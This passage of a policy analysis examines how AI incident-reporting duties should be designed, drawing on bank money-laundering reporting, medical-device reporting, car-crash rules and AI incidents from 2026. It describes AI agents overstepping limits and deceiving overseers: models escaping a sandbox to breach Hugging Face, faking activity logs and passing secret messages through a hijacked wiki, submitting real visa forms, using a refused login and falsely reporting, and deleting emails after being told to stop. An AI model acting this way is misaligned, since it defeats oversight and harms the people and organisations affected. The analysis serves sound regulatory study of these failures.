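where m is the cost of monitoring, c is the cost of filing a report, α is the share of transactions that are laundering, and δ is the probability that the signal is right. In words, filing must be expensive enough compared with monitoring. Otherwise, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor its customers will also make it report all of them.

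With the numbers above, monitoring can cost up to 2.7 times as much as filing. If a simpler form cut the cost of filing from $100 to $30, the limit on the cost of monitoring would fall to $81. A bank that pays $100 to monitor would then either ignore the transactions or report every one, whatever the fine. A more accurate signal would raise the limit. If the signal were right 90% of the time, monitoring could cost up to 7.2 times as much as filing.

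This is a problem for proposals to let companies report AI near misses on short, easy forms, because the effort of filing is one of the few reasons a company that fears penalties has to be selective. Better monitoring of AI agents would help, because a company that can tell real failures from harmless oddities has less reason to report both.

Takáts suggests several remedies. The government could reduce fines to the middle range, or promise banks with a good reporting record that it will not fine them for some period. It could also charge a fee for each report, so that banks take into account that every extra report makes the others less useful. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that banks would still have a reason to be selective but would not pay more overall.

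The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A government more worried about laundering will investigate more and uncover more of the cases that banks did not report. The same fine then puts more pressure on banks to report. Takáts concludes that the United States may have made a mistake by raising penalties after the attacks of September 2001.

### Why the flood matters less if the receiver can sort

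The model's worst result depends on the government being unable to tell reports apart. Real reports contain details that may let an agency pick out the important ones.

Suppose that companies using AI notice 10,000 odd events in a year, 20 of them real failures, and that an agency has time to read 500 reports. If the companies report only the 400 events that look worst, the agency reads them all and finds the 15 real failures among them. If they fear being penalized for silence and report all 10,000, the agency can read only 500 of the reports.

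| Filer | Reports sent | Real failures among them | How the agency chooses what to read | Real failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 400 | 15 | Reads everything | 15 |
| Frightened | 10,000 | 20 | Picks 500 at random | 1 on average |
| Frightened | 10,000 | 20 | Automated triage puts 80% of real failures in the top 500 | 16 |

The frightened filer sends the same reports in the second and third cases, but the agency finds 1 failure in one case and 16 in the other. How much a flood of reports dilutes the information therefore depends on how well the agency can sort them. With good enough sorting, the flood is slightly better than careful filing, because the careful filer wrongly held back five real failures.

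But triage must put more than 75% of the real failures in the top 500 for the agency to find more than it did from the careful filer. If triage put only half of them there, the agency would find 10. Even at 80%, companies would have to write 9,600 additional reports for the agency to find one additional failure.

Triage is also limited to the information in the reports. A company that files everything has little time to describe each event, and the agency no longer knows which 400 the company found most worrying. The agency could ask filers to rate each event on the form. Italy requires banks to do this, and researchers there have compared the banks' ratings with those of the agency that receives the reports.

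### The American evidence

Takáts compared national figures for fines, reports and prosecutions. Fines and restitution payments for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. SARs also increased steeply. But federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered remained at around 8% of GDP.

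The rise in reports and fall in prosecutions match what the model predicts when fines are too high. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001. The figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, whereas a SAR can lead to a prosecution for fraud or another crime. And prosecutions began to fall well before the Riggs and AmSouth cases of 2004, which bankers said had frightened them most. The figures cover one country and have no comparison group, so they cannot show that fines made the reports less useful.

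### Two Italian studies

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) provides a better test because it compares banks that faced different pressure at the same time. It examines quarterly reports from 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, when the authorities inspected 325 of them. It compares the change in each inspected bank's reporting with the change at uninspected banks, giving more weight to those that resembled the inspected ones.

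After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates each one for risk from 0 to 5. Reports rated 3 or higher increased by about 1.7 per bank each quarter, and lower-rated reports by about 1.6. The proportion of higher-rated reports did not change significantly, which suggests that the banks were not simply adding weaker reports.

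The increase came mainly from banks against which the authorities took action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. Inspections that led to no action had little effect. So pressure produced more reports, but about as many useful ones as poor ones.

The banks' own ratings were less reliable. After an inspection, the number of reports that banks rated high-risk rose by 17%, while the number they rated low-risk rose by only 7%. The agency saw no such shift towards riskier reports. The banks may have believed they were finding riskier transactions, or they may have wanted to look more diligent. Either way, an agency should be wary of relying on ratings from filers who fear punishment.

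The study's results are compatible with Takáts's model, in which more pressure should improve reporting by banks that report too little. Many of these banks were probably reporting too little to begin with. The median bank filed only two reports a quarter, and the authorities acted against banks whose compliance they had found inadequate. The study did not compare small fines with large ones, and it measured the agency's view of each report, not whether anyone was convicted. All four economists worked for the Bank of Italy, which carried out many of the inspections and houses the agency that carried out the rest.

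*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), a later study, was less encouraging. It examined Italy's provinces from 2009 to 2012, just after the country had given banks more freedom to judge what was suspicious, and concluded that banks had begun to report on weaker evidence. The agency dismissed 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008, but 20.7% in 2009 and 13.1% in 2010. The share of incoming reports it had not analysed rose from about 8% in 2008 to 37% in 2011.

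Dismissals then fell to about 4% in 2011 and 5% in 2012, and the share of unanalysed reports returned to about 8% in 2012. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to a new computer system for receiving and processing reports. The agency also increased its staff from 97 to 121. This supports the point about sorting, since the agency dealt with a flood by improving its own work while banks continued to send more reports. But processing reports faster should not make them better founded, so the new system explains the smaller backlog better than it explains the fall in dismissals.

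The evidence that banks lowered their standards is also partly circular. The researchers could not see how much evidence a bank required before reporting, so they inferred it from the number of reports relative to the number of crimes in each province. More reports therefore counted as lower standards almost by definition. The researchers also could not directly measure the laundering that banks missed, and inferred from their model that it had fallen. They did not test a change in fines, although they suggest that severe penalties for missed cases, with no formal penalty for needless reports, could explain the banks' behavior.

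### The Dutch exception and how it ended

The Netherlands once looked like the best evidence for low fines. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compared it with the United States after both had given banks more discretion. American banks filed more and more reports. In the Netherlands, reports from businesses other than money-transfer firms fell by half, from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. The Dutch financial intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports in 2007 to be suspicious. Dutch money-laundering convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

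Dutch businesses faced low penalties for failing to report. The maximum fine was €150,000, and prosecutors settled about three-quarters of the cases that reached them for between €175 and €11,250. In the United States, individual banks had paid tens of millions of dollars in penalties.

But other things differed too. In 2005 the Netherlands also raised the cash threshold for banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced the number of reports even if fear of penalties had not changed. Money laundering had been a separate crime there only since 2001, so convictions might have risen anyway as prosecutors became used to the new law. The Dutch agency was also unusually good at sorting reports. It could compare them with police, tax and social security records and spot, for example, a person with a very low income who was buying jewels. Unger and van Waarden note that this reduced privacy.

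They also doubted that the United States could copy the Dutch approach just by cutting fines. American businesses fear lawsuits and aggressive regulators as well as fines, and a long tradition of severe punishment would make lower fines politically difficult.

The Dutch exception did not last. Banks had sent 5,900 reports in 2007. They sent nearly 250,000 in 2020 and more than 530,000 in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026). FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024* shows that the unit received almost 3.5 million reports from all sources that year, up from just over 2 million in 2023, but the number of transactions it declared suspicious fell from 180,578 to 118,408.

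This looks much like crying wolf, and fear may well have contributed. DNB, the Dutch central bank, which supervises banks' reporting, says they stepped up compliance as its enforcement powers grew. But a badly written rule can produce a flood without any increase in fear. Couvée's *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations* describes an earlier surge of roughly 358,000 reports that institutions had to file solely because the transactions involved countries on an EU blacklist. Fewer than 1% contained potential evidence of a crime.

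It is hard to know how useful the later reports were. The Court of Audit found that the quality of reports varied between banks, but neither the agency nor DNB checked it. Without measuring quality, nobody can tell whether a higher fine has improved reporting or made it worse.

### Reporting on a customer and reporting on oneself

If a bank files a needless report, most of the harm falls on the customer it reported and on the officials who have to read it. A deployer that files one bears much of the harm itself, because it is reporting on its own conduct or on a product it chose. The report could lead to a lawsuit, upset customers or reveal that the deployer ignored a warning.

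Takáts's model leaves out this cost, but it is easy to add. Suppose a deployer sees an odd event that has about a 31% chance of being a real failure. If the deployer does not report a real failure, the government has a 5% chance of discovering it and would impose a $50,000 fine. Silence would then cost the deployer about $770 on average. A bank in the same position would file a report if filing cost $100. But if reporting also exposed the deployer to an average of $2,000 in legal costs, the deployer would stay silent. The fine would have to exceed about $136,500 before reporting became cheaper than silence.

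Liability therefore works like a badly designed reporting fee. Takáts's fee would be the same for every report, whereas liability is usually greatest for the failures that did the most harm. A company might file many reports about trivial events and keep quiet about the grave ones, perhaps even using the trivial reports as cover. Unger and van Waarden raise the possibility that banks deliberately bury the government in data to protect their customers, and a company has more reason to protect itself than a bank has to protect its customers.

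Even an enormous fine does little to encourage reporting when nobody is likely to discover the failure, as with the purchasing agent's borrowed login. Money laundering is more likely to be discovered, because police may uncover it while investigating another crime and then ask why the bank did not report it.

A fine can also discourage a company from looking for failures. In Takáts's model, the government fines a bank for unreported laundering even if the bank never monitored the transaction. But if an AI law punished only companies that knew about a failure and did not report it, a deployer could avoid both the fine and the lawsuit by not monitoring its agents. Such a law would also need to require some monitoring.

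The manufacturer is more likely to report a fault that is clearly the developer's than to report the borrowed login. It could present the login as a fault in the developer's model, which would give it a reason to report. But the report would still expose the manufacturer's own mistake, and the manufacturer may depend on the developer for support.

A safe harbour can turn a penalty that was just high enough to end silence into one that causes a flood of reports. Suppose lawmakers set a fine of $140,000 to overcome the fear of lawsuits, and later protect deployers who report from those lawsuits. The deployer is then in the same position as the bank, for which any fine above $74,000 made it worthwhile to report everything. Lawmakers who add a safe harbour should therefore reconsider the penalty at the same time.

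### Hospitals and faulty devices

American hospitals are in much the same position as deployers. They use devices that other companies make, and a report of a patient's injury may reveal the hospital's own mistake as well as a fault in the device. The main problem with hospitals' reporting has been too few reports rather than too many.

At first, hospitals had no legal duty to report problems with medical devices. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) found that they made 83% of their reports orally and without documentation. For 85% of the problems, they repaired or replaced parts to prevent a recurrence. Fewer than 1% of the problems reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the more serious a problem was, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it. Liability would produce this pattern if it discouraged hospitals from reporting the most serious problems.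 But 53% of the health professionals surveyed did not know that the FDA had a reporting system, so many may have stayed silent for that reason instead.

A law Congress passed in 1990 requires hospitals and nursing homes to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days when a medical device may have caused a death. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who made the device.

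The legal duty to report did not end underreporting. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) compared reports from manufacturers with those from hospitals and other facilities. Between fiscal years 1992 and 1995, the facilities did not report about 5,000 deaths that the law may have required them to report. The FDA knew about these deaths only because the manufacturers had reported them.

Meanwhile, although some failures were going unreported, manufacturers were sending the FDA more reports than it could keep up with. It received almost four times as many from them in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the previous four years. It gave priority to reports of deaths and serious injuries, and left almost 50,000 reports of malfunctions waiting for nearly two years, although these might have warned it of faults before anyone was hurt.

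Two later scandals showed the harm this silence could do. Surgeons used power morcellators to cut up growths in the uterus and remove them through small incisions. If a growth contained an undetected cancer, the device could spread it. A 2017 GAO study found that the FDA had cleared the first morcellator in 1991 but received its first reports of such cases only in December 2013. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, the FDA had received no reports linking morcellators to the spread of cancer before the press covered the problem in 2013. It then received nearly 300 by September 2016.

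Fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason for this silence. GAO also pointed out that the cases might not have seemed reportable because the device had worked as intended, cutting and removing tissue without breaking. An AI agent's failure could likewise seem unreportable if the agent completed its task, but in a way nobody wanted.

The other scandal concerned duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass down the throat and that can carry infections between patients. KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths* describes a patient who died at Huntington Memorial Hospital. The hospital had learned from tests that the infection was probably related to 14 others caused by contaminated scopes, but it did not report the death to the FDA or the manufacturer.

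The FDA inspected 17 hospitals where one of these devices might have harmed patients but no matching reports seemed to exist, according to The Cancer Letter (2016). The inspectors found widespread under-reporting (Insurance Journal, 2016). The hospitals were not a random sample, since the FDA picked ones where reports appeared to be missing. But the agency also compared the number of hospitals in the country with the number of reports it received, and concluded that other hospitals were reporting little or nothing too. Hospital staff often did not know the rules or had no training in them, according to MassDevice.

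Hospitals also had little reason to fear a penalty. The law allowed fines, but by late 2016 the FDA had not yet enforced the hospitals' duty to report, according to The National Law Review. The hospitals' silence therefore shows that a legal duty can achieve very little if staff do not know about it and nobody enforces it, but it does not show that penalties fail.

The manufacturers' reports kept growing, and the FDA received more than 1.4 million device reports in 2015, according to Medtech Insight's *Adverse Events Stack Up At FDA*. Industry experts complained in the article that some firms reported too much, while the industry as a whole might be reporting too little. Similarly, a large AI developer with automated monitoring and a legal department might report everything, while the businesses that use its models report almost nothing. Raising the fine for everyone would then add to the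 developer's reports, and might have no effect on a business that has never heard of the duty to report.

For such businesses, training and inspections would probably help more than a higher fine. The FDA also has MedSun, a network of about 300 hospitals that report voluntarily. An AI regulator could recruit a similar group of deployers and teach them what to look for. It could then compare their reports with those from other deployers to estimate how many failures the others were missing or keeping quiet about.

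## Whether a threshold can catch failures that have done no harm

Every duty to report needs a threshold, the condition that makes an event reportable. In 2026 AI agents repeatedly did things nobody had asked them to do, mostly causing little or no measurable harm. Regulators and lawyers then had to decide whether the existing thresholds covered these events.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and confined them to a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

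Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could share information, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's monitoring missed the message board. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that an unrelated outage brought the board to light about two months later. The breach injured nobody, and the financial loss seems to have been small.

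### California's test for deception

Three of California's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The breach could therefore qualify only under the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena divide this category into three elements, and an event must meet all three.

The threshold requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may just have been using every available means of solving the task, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they did. Later evidence makes deception more likely. Mission Local reports that METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked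 parts of their activity logs.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this requirement. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says instead that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour.

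Finally, the event must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. A break-in with limited losses falls far short of the law's figures for a catastrophe, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The agents' ability to hack on their own increases the risk, but so do most improvements in AI models.

A test that requires all three elements is much stricter than one that requires a single element. Suppose a lawyer thinks each element has a 60% chance of applying, independently of the others. The chance that all three apply is then about 22%.

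California officials concluded that the breach was not reportable. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable for ordinary hacking, but here the AI company's own models were the attackers. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

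### Whether EU law covers an unreleased model

In the EU, the main dispute is whether the AI Act's reporting duty applies to a model that its developer has not released. Küsters, of the think tank CEP, argues that the breach probably falls outside that duty. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55, applies to developers of models already on the market. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released.

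Bastians and Herbosch take the opposite view of the breach. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more generally that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public.

Two details suggest that the Act applied. First, OpenAI's agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company distinguished from its "pre-release" model. If Sol was already on the market when the breach happened, OpenAI already had reporting duties for it. Second, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so an accidental escape might not count.

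Even if the Act covers the models, the breach must also qualify as a serious incident, which requires harm. Hugging Face might argue that the break-in seriously harmed its property, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the Act's definition are vague or undefined. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but that doesn't settle whether the law required it to, because a company that is unsure may report as a precaution. Some bankers would call that defensive filing, but in this case the regulator learned about an important event.

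Küsters points out that developers run their most demanding tests before release, so an exemption for testing leaves out some of the most revealing failures. Independent aviation investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary flights. He wants the European Commission to explain how developers should report serious incidents that happen during testing.

### A German wiki and 20 visa forms

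In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI, whose leadership had known for weeks, confirmed it on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

OpenAI then confirmed it considered the incident a case of misalignment, and the Commission later said it had received a report. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had sent it, although the Act requires reports "without undue delay". If OpenAI waited until the researchers made the takeover public, its report was late even counting from the date its leadership knew.

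But the duty may not have applied. Nobody has shown that the agents did measurable harm, and the deadlines in the EU's code of practice depend on the kind of harm. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission also confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on a different incident, known as "RubyGems". It adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether OpenAI should have reported both incidents, one or neither.

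A reportable event may be quite minor, as the visa applications filed by an Anthropic model show. Hoefer writes that Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy, but it submitted the real form 20 times across May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

California's fourth category would probably not cover the visa forms, because the model does not seem to have deceived anyone. It carried out its task in the wrong place, and the same behaviour could have done real damage on a website that accepted payments or changed official records.

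### Four kinds of threshold

Lawmakers could base a threshold on the harm an event caused, the harm it could have caused, a list of behaviours, or whether the event surprised the operator. The table shows how each option applies to the incidents above and to the invented case of the purchasing agent.

| Case | Serious harm done | Harm that could have followed | Listed behaviour | Surprise to the operator |
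|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German wiki | No | Arguable | Yes, if the list covers other people's systems | Yes |
| Visa forms | No | Arguable | Yes, if the list covers other people's systems | Yes |
| Purchasing agent | No | Arguable | Yes, if the list covers refused access | Depends who notices |

A threshold based on serious harm covers disasters but not the purchasing agent's borrowing of the login, however often it happens. Such a threshold leads to little defensive filing as long as companies can tell whether the harm occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find that companies can't always tell under existing laws. For example, a developer cannot easily determine from its data whether it has infringed a fundamental right. California's figures are clear, but a breach that caused documented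 psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below them. EU rules for financial firms use lower figures that a company can check, such as an outage that affects 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours.

Lowering the harm threshold would not help when the company can't see the harm. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the developer may have a record of the conversation but not know what the person did next. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result.

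A threshold based on the harm that could have followed catches near misses, but somebody has to imagine what might have happened. The US government's voluntary guidance, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), applies this kind of test by defining a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Managers at the manufacturer might disagree about whether the login could have approved a fraudulent payment or could only buy supplies. Almost any error could have done harm somewhere, and after an accident an earlier oddity will look like a foreseeable warning. This threshold is therefore the closest to the banks' duty to report suspicion and invites the most defensive filing.

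Gomez and colleagues narrow the test by asking whether the near miss revealed a way of failing that affects other systems or countries. They built this into eight criteria, assessed against the law as it stood in April 2026, for deciding which incidents need an international response. Of the ten incidents they tested, five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. One alert concerned an exposed database at a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The exposure had done little harm, so a test of severity alone would have missed it. But ten cases are few, and Gomez and colleagues made the judgements themselves. Deployers would also struggle to apply the near-miss test, because they seldom know whether a failure affects anyone else.

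If the threshold is a list of behaviours, a failure is reportable whenever the AI system did something on the list, whether or not it caused harm. International health rules similarly require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues take the same approach to theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control, and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

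NIST's broader definition of a control incident covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls. The controls can be implicit, and the examples include unauthorised financial transactions and exploiting a weakness that a person introduced by mistake. The purchasing agent's order fits both examples, although somebody would still have to decide whether it was "significant". The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but NIST says it may also apply to deployers.

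Companies can check a list of acts more easily than they can judge a risk, so a list gives them less reason to file reports just in case. But if a listed act is common, even accurate reporting could produce a very large number of reports, as it did with large cash transactions. A list also misses any failure that its writers did not foresee. For example, a list that covers the use of forbidden logins might miss an agent that secretly persuaded another agent to place the order.

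The list should also leave out the model's intent. Gomez and colleagues excluded intent from their criteria because people can rarely determine it when an incident first comes in and do not need it to decide whether to escalate. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that when Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test, it guessed credentials that it believed were within the test's scope. California's rule about deception might not cover that case, but a rule about entering other people's systems would, whatever the model believed.

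A threshold based on surprise can catch failures that no list includes. OpenAI's voluntary framework comes close to using such a threshold, since its first six reports describe "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. People who notice surprising behaviour also have to tell someone who can act on it. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), OpenAI introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues at the same time.

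But surprise depends on what the operator expected, and a company can always say that it expected the behaviour. METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so its staff may no longer find cheating surprising. A failure could therefore stop being reportable because it had become common, even if newer models made it more dangerous. At the manufacturer, the employee who owns the login might be very surprised, while an engineer who has seen agents find workarounds before might not be.

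This vagueness makes it easy for a company to excuse not reporting. But if regulators judged companies in hindsight and punished them, it would encourage companies to file reports just to protect themselves. Surprise is therefore better suited to voluntary reports, or to a count of unusual events, than to a duty backed by fines.

### How car regulators revised a threshold

American regulators have had to revise a reporting threshold for another automated technology. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes of self-driving vehicles, and of cars whose software steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. A company had one day to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, an air bag inflated, or a vehicle needed towing. Companies reported other crashes of self-driving vehicles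 monthly.

The order applied if the software had been running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without that window, a crash could have gone unreported because the system switched off just before the collision.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 lengthened the reporting deadline from one day to five. For cars with a supervising driver, towing alone no longer required a report. Companies also no longer had to report minor crashes of self-driving vehicles unless they expected the property damage to exceed $1,000.

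These changes reduced the paperwork for crashes that had probably hurt nobody. But they also reduced the information available about software faults, because a crash that requires only a tow truck can reveal the same fault as one that inflates an air bag. Figures from before and after June 2025 are also harder to compare.

An AI regulator could copy two features of the order: its list of facts that companies can check, and its separate schedule for minor events. A list is easier to revise than a general test because the agency can remove one item without changing the others. But every version of the order covered only crashes, so a company did not have to report a car that ran a red light at an empty junction. The order also did not collect the distance each company's vehicles had driven, so nobody could work out crash rates from the reports alone.

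### A sample rule with two levels

A rule for AI agents could require companies to report a few observable acts promptly and everything else as periodic counts. It might read as follows.

*Prompt notice.* An organisation that operates an AI agent must send a short notice within five working days of learning that the agent:

- used a login, permission or system after someone had refused or withdrawn its access
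- gave a false account of an action that involved money, access rights or stored data
- disabled, altered or evaded a log, a monitor or a means of stopping it
- entered or changed another organisation's system without authorisation

*The organisation must send the notice whether or not the act caused harm, and need not establish why it happened. It need send only one notice for each kind of act, for each version of a model, in each quarter.*

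An organisation whose agents carry out more than 10,000 tasks in a quarter must file a periodic count. For each version of a model, the count must give how many tasks the agents carried out, how many the organisation checked, how often it found each listed act, and how many other unexpected actions its staff recorded. If the rate of a listed act has more than doubled since the previous quarter, the organisation must report the increase in a prompt notice.

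The purchasing agent's case would meet the first two items, because the agent used a login after the system refused it permission and then gave a false account of the purchase. The manufacturer could describe both in one notice. The Hugging Face breach, the wiki and the visa forms would probably all meet the fourth item. For the visa forms, someone would have to decide whether a test model was authorised to submit applications because the website was open to the public. The rule should therefore specify that public access does not authorise an agent to go beyond its task.

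False statements by an agent are the hardest item to limit. Language models often get facts wrong, and a duty to report every error would be unworkable. The sample rule therefore covers only false statements about the agent's own actions, and only where money, access rights or data are at stake. A company would not have to report an agent that gave the wrong date for a meeting, but it would have to report one that falsely said it had saved a customer's records.

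The limit of one notice per quarter prevents a busy firm from filing the same report hundreds of times. Suppose a firm's agents carry out a million tasks in a quarter and use access they were refused once in every 10,000 tasks. The firm would send one notice and record 100 cases in its count, assuming it found them all. A firm could send at most four initial notices per model version each quarter, so the national total could reach 200,000 a quarter if 50,000 deployers each used one version. Most would probably send none, but nobody knows how common these acts are.

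The duty to report a doubled rate adapts a proposal by Gomez and colleagues for constant, low-level harms. They point out that banks already monitor fraud losses this way and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the hard part is finding a normal rate to compare with. A rise from one case to three could be chance, so a real rule would also need a minimum number of cases.

Periodic reporting has some precedent. SB 53, in the text published by the law firm Sidley, provides for large frontier developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Counts of specific acts would be easier to compare between companies than these summaries.

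### Who could game the rule

The easiest way for a deployer to avoid reporting that an agent used access it was refused is to refuse it nothing. If the manufacturer gave its agent every login, the agent could not use one without permission, and the firm would have nothing to report under the first item, but the agent would be much more dangerous. Regulators could reduce this incentive by asking deployers to list each agent's access in the quarterly count, and by treating any access an agent does not need for its task as refused.

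A deployer could also avoid learning about failures. The deadline starts only when the deployer knows about the act, so one that never compares its agent's reports with its records will rarely find a false report. The count of tasks checked would show if a deployer had checked none. But a deployer could check only easy tasks, or split each job into many small ones to make its failure rate look lower. The rule would need a common definition of a task and some random checks.

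Developers could game the rule without filing anything themselves. A developer could release a slightly changed version every few weeks, so that each version had its own short record and a pattern was harder to see. It could also write contracts that required deployers to bring failures to it first, then ask them to wait while it investigated. Regulators could group related versions and forbid contracts that delay a notice.

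A developer might also train a model to avoid the listed acts without making it safer in other ways. For example, the agent might stop using forbidden logins but find an employee willing to approve whatever it asked for. The rule protects against this only by counting other unexpected actions, and that count relies on staff who have little reason to record them.

Deployers might over-report failures when the blame falls on someone else. A manufacturer in a dispute with its developer could describe a badly configured permission as refused access. Since the rule doesn't require deployers to state a cause, the regulator should not treat a notice as proof that the model was at fault.

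Finally, the rule depends on records that the agent may be able to change. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, and a deployer that relied on such logs could report in good faith that nothing had happened. The deployer would need to keep its logs where the agent could not alter them.

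## Whether deployers can recognise an alignment failure

A deployer can report that its agent used a login that wasn't its own without explaining why this happened, but somebody eventually has to work out the cause. An alignment failure can look just like the effect of a vague instruction, a software fault or an outside attack. The deployer and the developer each hold some of the evidence that would tell these causes apart.

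### Who holds the evidence

The manufacturer can see the order, the purchasing agent's message that everything went normally, and any complaint from the colleague whose name is on the order. Its access logs should show that the purchasing system refused the agent and then accepted the colleague's login. The manufacturer also knows what its staff told the agent to do.

The developer may have the model's full reasoning (the text the model writes before it acts), while customers often see only a summary. The developer also knows how it trained the model and what it changed in the latest version. It can rerun the task and look for the same failure at other customers.

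If the manufacturer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can keep the model's reasoning and rerun the task, but only the developer knows how it trained the model.

Many deployers keep less evidence than they could. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports a Salt Security survey in which only 12.5% of organisations could consistently trace an agent's activity from the first instruction to the final output. Salt Security sells security software, so it benefits from alarming figures.

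### Three groups of causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that accident investigators use to study human error. It sorts the causes of an incident into three groups.

*System factors* are part of the agent wherever anyone uses it. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used to train it, and the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). They also include the scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes messages between the model, the user and the agent's tools.

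*Contextual factors* are specific to the job, such as an unclear task, a tool that fails or gives the agent too much access, or a web page that contains false information or planted instructions.

*Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent handled the information it received. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The purchasing agent might have overlooked the refusal, mistaken it for a temporary fault, decided that finishing the order mattered more, or selected the wrong account by accident. These labels describe behaviour and don't assume that the agent thinks like a person.

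An alignment failure doesn't fit into any one group because it usually has a chain of causes. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks (system), the purchasing system then refused it access (context), and the model chose to get around the refusal (cognition). Each cause may need a different remedy. The developer could change the training, while the manufacturer could remove the stored password the same afternoon, before anyone has established the full cause.

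An incident from February 2026 shows how easily people can misread a failure. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but to take no action without her approval. It started deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the model had apparently lost her instruction from its working memory as the agent condensed a very large inbox.

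The agent may therefore have lost the instruction rather than disobeyed it. But when Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. A model can give this answer whether or not the rule was still in its memory when it acted, but a deployer might well copy the answer into a report as the cause.

### Which records would separate the explanations

| Explanation for the borrowed login | What the records would show | Who is likely to hold them |
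|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | Nobody told the agent what to do if the system refused it | Manufacturer |
| Software fault | The refusal never reached the agent, or a tool supplied the login automatically | Manufacturer and the suppliers of its tools |
| Outside attack | The agent read a planted instruction shortly before it used the login | Manufacturer, if it keeps what the agent read |
| Alignment failure | The agent received a clear refusal and no planted instruction, but looked for another way in | Manufacturer for the events; developer for the reasoning, reruns and other customers |

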